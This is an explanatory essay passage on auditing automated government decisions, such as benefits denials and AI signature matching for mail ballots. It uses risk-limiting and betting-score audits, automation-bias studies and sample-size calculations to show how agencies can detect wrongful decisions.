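An agency can also underpay a claim without denying it. Accountants have a similar problem, because a ledger entry may be slightly or entirely wrong. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) extends risk-limiting audits to such cases. Its method estimates what fraction of the money in a set of transactions is misreported. Auditors can sample large transactions more often and can use an AI model's predictions about which ones look suspicious. Good predictions reduce the number of transactions auditors have to check. If the predictions are useless, the method gradually stops using them, and its guarantee still holds.

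The benefits audit can handle partial errors with a small change. The reviewer gives each case an error x between 0 (entirely right) and 1 (entirely wrong), and the auditor multiplies the score by 1.0153 − 0.7653x. If the agency paid £300 of the £400 it owed, x is 0.25 and the multiplier is about 0.82. When the average error is 2 per cent, the multiplier averages 1, so the expected score stays the same after each case and the same limit of 1 in 20 applies.

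*Auditing Fairness by Betting*, by Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), uses a similar score to test whether a model treats two groups alike. An imaginary gambler bets on each case that the model's average result differs between the groups. If the averages are the same, the gambler can't expect to make money, so large winnings are evidence of unequal treatment. Auditors can check the score at any time without weakening the test, and can sample some groups more heavily than others if they know the sampling probabilities. Chugg and colleagues tried this on standard research datasets, where the outcomes were already recorded, but a benefits agency would have to pay people to establish them.

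The agency could also use a betting score as an alarm after the software has passed. This time the auditor multiplies the score by 0.94/0.98 for a right denial and by 3 for a wrong one, and raises the alarm at 20. If the error rate never exceeds 2 per cent, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 per cent, however long the auditor runs the same score. But the score shrinks with every right denial, so after months of good results it would be slow to reveal a new fault. The auditor should start a new score at 1 whenever the software changes, and accept up to a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time. If an update pushes the error rate to 12 per cent, the new score will reach 20 within about 43 cases on average. An agency that redetermined ten random denials a day would usually get the alarm within a week.

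### One winner, or 10,000 claimants

Scanners can misread a few hundred ballots without changing who wins, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. In benefits decisions, a wrongful approval doesn't make up for a wrongful denial. An agency that passes the audit may still have wrongly denied nearly 200 people. If the true rate of wrongful denials is 0.5 per cent, 50 people were wrongly denied, and a sample of 370 cases will include about two of them. The other 48 still need a way to appeal, and the agency's passing the audit should never count as evidence against any of them.

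Auditors can find more of these people by following up each error. Cen and Alur argue that an auditor should at least have black-box access, meaning the auditor can submit any input and see the output. Suppose a reviewer finds that the software wrongly denied a claim that was missing a wage report. The auditor could resubmit the claim with the report added and see whether the answer changed. If it did, the agency could search all 10,000 denials for other missing wage reports.

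As in testing before use, a good overall rate can hide a badly treated group, so each group that matters needs its own audit. If only 200 of the denials concern people who changed their names, it is simpler to review all of them. The federal samples are too small to divide by group. In California, auditors found that 36 per cent of 128 nonseparation denials were wrong, a sample so small that the plausible range was 27 to 45 per cent even without dividing it into subgroups.

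More audits also raise the chance of a wrong pass. If ten groups have error rates over the limit, the chance that at least one passes could be about 40 per cent. The agency could lower the risk limit to 0.5 per cent for each group, which would require 349 cases without an error instead of 198.

The list of denials leaves out some people, who may have given up halfway through an online form or never applied because a neighbour's claim had failed. The federal programme also removes sampled denials if the claimant has since withdrawn the claim. An agency can keep other cases out of the audit by never deciding them, such as by leaving payments on hold for months during a fraud investigation. The auditor should count a long hold as a denial and contact a sample of people who started an application but did not finish it.

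Timing is another problem. A county can finish its audit before declaring the result official, but a claimant may fall behind on rent while waiting for the auditors. Delaying a denial helps the claimant only if the agency pays in the meantime. Paying 10,000 people £100 each for an extra week would cost £1 million, much of which the agency might never recover. A large agency could limit the delay by having 20 reviewers redetermine 198 cases in a day. A smaller one with 90 automatic refusals a week should have staff check them all before they take effect.

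The state can delay demands for repayment and accusations of fraud with much less harm, because it can still collect a debt a month later. If Michigan had audited each batch of MiDAS's findings before sending the letters, very few letters would have gone out.

### When reviewers know the software's answer

The audit also depends on reviewers noticing wrong denials. If they miss a fifth of them, a true error rate of 2.5 per cent will look like 2 per cent. If they miss half, a true rate of 4 per cent will also look like 2 per cent.

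People who have seen a machine's answer can miss many of its errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast scans, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 45 per cent.

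Staff do not always defer to software. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, probably because they had other information about the family. In Michigan, a later review reportedly found that 85 per cent of purely automated fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those in which staff had some part. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but human involvement did not guarantee a correct decision.

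A reviewer should therefore receive the evidence without the software's score or the refusal letter. If the sample contains only denials, the reviewer will still know what the software decided in every case, so the auditor should mix in a similar number of approved claims. This doubles the work, but it also shows how often the agency pays people who don't qualify. The auditor could also add some old cases with well-established answers to measure how many errors the reviewers miss.

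### Judgements and forecasts

For decisions that require judgement, two reviewers can each decide the case again without seeing the software's answer or each other's. The auditor could count a denial as wrong if both reviewers would have approved the claim, right if both would have denied it, and half wrong if they disagree. A half-wrong case multiplies the score by about 0.63 and adds about 31 cases to the audit. But if experienced reviewers disagree on one case in five, the average error is at least 10 per cent even when the software makes no other mistakes, so the software could never pass an audit with a 2 per cent limit.

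A comparison with staff is more realistic. The agency would assign incoming cases at random to the software or to staff, and reviewers would decide a mixture of both again without knowing who had decided each case first. If they would reverse 12 per cent of the software's denials and 9 per cent of the staff's, the agency would need about 1,600 denials from each side for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. This could show that the software is worse than the people it replaces, but it could not show that the decisions of either are right.

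Nobody can tell whether a forecast was right by reviewing the case file. But a child protection agency can hide the risk score from staff for a random half of families, as suggested earlier, and compare the number of serious injuries in the two groups. If 2 per cent of children are seriously injured without the score and 1.5 per cent with it, the agency would need about 10,800 children in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. Many local agencies would take years to see that many children.

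This comparison can show whether using the score helps overall, but not which families it misjudged. If the comparison shows that a forecasting tool doesn't help, the sensible response is to stop using it, because reviewing every file would only produce more forecasts.

### Signatures on mail ballots

Election offices also make decisions about individual people, and some now use software to help with one of them, checking signatures on mail ballot envelopes. Many states compare the signature on the envelope with signatures on file before they count the ballot. If the signatures don't appear to match, the voter may have to confirm the signature for the ballot to count.

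In 2024, ten North Carolina counties tested signature-matching software without letting it affect which ballots counted. According to The Fulcrum's opinion article *A Democracy Cannot Run on an AI Model*, the software flagged about 11 per cent of signatures as failing to match, and people approved most of those. Neither figure measures how often the software accepted a signature it should have flagged.

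Flagging so many genuine signatures may also make the human check less careful. Suppose 1 envelope in 1,000 has someone else's signature, and the software flags all of those and 11 per cent of the genuine ones. More than 99 per cent of the flagged envelopes will then be genuine, and staff who approve a hundred in a row may approve the next one out of habit. Staff who trust the flag could make the opposite mistake and reject envelopes from voters whose handwriting has changed because of age or illness.

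Suppose a county receives 20,000 mail ballots. The software accepts the signatures on 17,800 and flags 2,200, of which staff reject 100. With so few rejections, a second team should judge all 100 again rather than a sample, mixed with accepted envelopes so that the reviewers don't know which ones were rejected. The county should also contact each rejected voter while there is still time to fix the problem. The voter usually knows whether the signature is genuine, which makes signatures easier to audit than most decisions.

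The county could randomly draw 299 of the 17,800 envelopes that no person examined and ask those voters whether they had signed and returned a ballot. If all of them had, the county would have 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of the accepted signatures were false. Some voters won't answer, and the county can't assume that those signatures are genuine. The county also has to finish before staff open the envelopes, because afterwards nobody can tell which ballot came from which voter.

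A risk-limiting audit of the count would not find wrongly rejected ballots, because auditors sample only the ballots that were accepted. If a candidate wins by 60 votes and the county has rejected 100 envelopes, those rejections could have decided the contest even if every scanner worked perfectly. The county should therefore publish the number of rejections beside the margin and settle every disputed signature before making such a close result official.
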